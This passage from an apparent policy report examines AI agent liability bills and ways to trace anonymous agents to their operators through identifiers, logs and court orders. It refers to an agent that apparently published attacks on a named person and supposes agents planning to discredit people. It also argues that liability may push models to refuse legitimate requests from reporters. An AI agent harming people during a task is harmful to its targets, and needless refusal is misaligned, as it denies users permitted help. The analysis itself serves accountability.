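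- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*.
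- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems and let individuals sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. By treating AI systems as products, it would also rule out arguments based on Section 230, as Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* notes.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the AI LEAD Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal use. That definition would include a hobbyist running an agent on a home computer.

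Ohm went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, under which a victim would not have to prove carelessness. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harms, so it would not help the target of a smear. Another of the institute's model bills would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with shares based on what each contributed. The developer would remain responsible as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Adding an ordinary personality file would probably not count as such an alteration. Retraining a model to remove its refusals is a substantial but foreseeable change.

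Some politicians want less liability or no new rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers from lawsuits if they disclosed more about how they train their models and what the models are meant to do, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Existing law may be adequate against a known person who ordered an attack, but it is much less adequate when the operator was careless or cannot be found.

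Developer liability could also make models refuse more requests. A provider that might have to pay damages for every false accusation has a reason to turn away reporters and whistleblowers who want help making true accusations. Congress could reduce that risk by holding providers liable only when they fail to use reasonable safeguards, though the target of an attack would then have to prove what those safeguards should have been.

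### Tracing an agent to its operator

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh called for rules to identify AI agents, trace their owners and hold operators liable, and to require platforms to enforce those rules. Identifying an agent does not necessarily reveal its owner. MJ Rathbun disclosed that it was an agent, but Shambaugh still did not know who ran it.

Some jurisdictions already require disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. California bans using undisclosed bots to mislead people into a purchase or a vote, which would not normally cover harassment. Even when a target learns through such a disclosure that an AI is writing to her, she does not learn who is behind it.

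An agent identifier could connect an agent to its operator. The operator would register with an organisation that checks their identity and issues a digital credential. The agent would present the credential when it opened an account or posted, and the platform would verify it. If the agent attacked someone, the victim could report the identifier, and a court could order the organisation to name the operator. Like a car's number plate, the identifier would lead to the registered operator but would not show who was using the agent at the time.

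A malicious operator would omit the identifier and pass the agent off as a person. To prevent this, platforms would have to detect agents without identifiers, and they would make some mistakes. The system would help more with careless operators, who have less reason to hide before anything goes wrong.

The table shows what each kind of record could add.

| Record | What it could show | If the operator is anonymous | If the operator is abroad |
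|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on an account | That software probably wrote the posts | Names nobody | Still useful to readers |
| Agent identifier | Who registered the agent | Leads to a name, unless it is stolen or false | Depends on whether the issuer answers foreign courts |
| Platform records | Email address, phone number, devices and logins | May lead only to a VPN and a rented number | An American platform can still hand over its own records |
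| Provider logs | Instructions, answers, times and payment details | Best remote evidence of whether someone ordered the attack | Available if the provider is within reach |
| Operator's computer | Full sessions, memory and earlier personality files | Out of reach until someone identifies the operator | Requires help from foreign police |

Platform records can show who controlled an account, but not whether that person told the agent to attack. Provider logs are better evidence of the operator's instructions, because each request to the model normally includes them along with recent messages. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of the research group Apollo Research recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. This text could show an agent forming a plan to discredit someone after an ordinary instruction. It would be weaker evidence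 than the operator's messages, because it may not fully explain what caused the action.

A provider that keeps logs for 30 days may have deleted them before a target finds a lawyer, so she should ask the provider early to preserve them. If the operator split the work between providers, the target would need to ask each one. A model running on the operator's own machine leaves no provider logs.

In the United States, someone attacked by an unknown person can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to order a company to reveal the account holder. Courts often require the plaintiff to first show evidence for the claim and try to notify the anonymous person. English courts can make similar orders against companies that were involved in wrongdoing. Each order costs money and may reveal only another lead, such as an email address at a different company.

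When Shambaugh appealed for the operator to come forward, he asked them to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is an easy way to prove control of an account without revealing a name, but it cannot prove that the person gave the agent its instructions or that any instructions they later publish are complete.

Finding an operator abroad may not be enough to hold them responsible. American courts will not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does or the claimant would have won under American law too. A target in London could therefore win an English judgment against an operator in Texas and still collect nothing. Police who harass dissidents for their own government have even less to fear from a foreign court.

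### Privacy, free expression and open-source software

A register of everyone who runs an agent would endanger dissidents in the same way as proof-of-personhood checks, and hackers could steal it. A narrower rule would require identifiers only for agents that contact strangers or publish under their own accounts, with names revealed only by court order. This would protect people in countries with independent courts but do little for those whose government controls the judges, so platforms should be able to refuse orders from such governments.

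People can also use defamation law against their critics. Maria Ressa herself was convicted of cyberlibel. Powerful people can sue to discover who wrote something embarrassing, even if they expect to lose. It helps to require evidence before a court reveals a name, and to let judges dismiss abusive lawsuits early. Neither measure removes the fear of a legal bill, which might be enough to silence a local blogger.

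AI companies could respond to liability by withdrawing from a country. Moody notes that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company would have little left to offer without generated answers. He quotes Bruce Schneier's reply that a company unwilling to stand by what its agents state does not deserve users' time or money. This is persuasive for a company that presents answers as reliable, but harder to apply to a tool that writes whatever its user asks for, since a word processor's maker does not stand by everything people write with it.

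Open-source developers give their software away, often earn nothing from it and cannot see how people use it. Dean Ball argues in his draft statute that differing state rules on how developers design, train and release models especially burden open-source communities and start-ups. The statute would leave states free to regulate how people use AI and to apply their general laws, including the common law and criminal law.

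Under that approach, the operator carries most of the responsibility, which is fair when the operator chose the target or ignored the risk. But targets go uncompensated when the operator has no money or cannot be found. The approach also gives developers little reason to fix a product that makes it easy for operators to be careless.

A narrower duty might avoid some of that burden. Agent software could require its operator's approval by default before publishing anything about a named private person. An open-source project could build this in without monitoring anyone, and an operator could switch it off. If the agent then attacked someone, the changed setting would be useful evidence that the operator had considered and accepted the risk.
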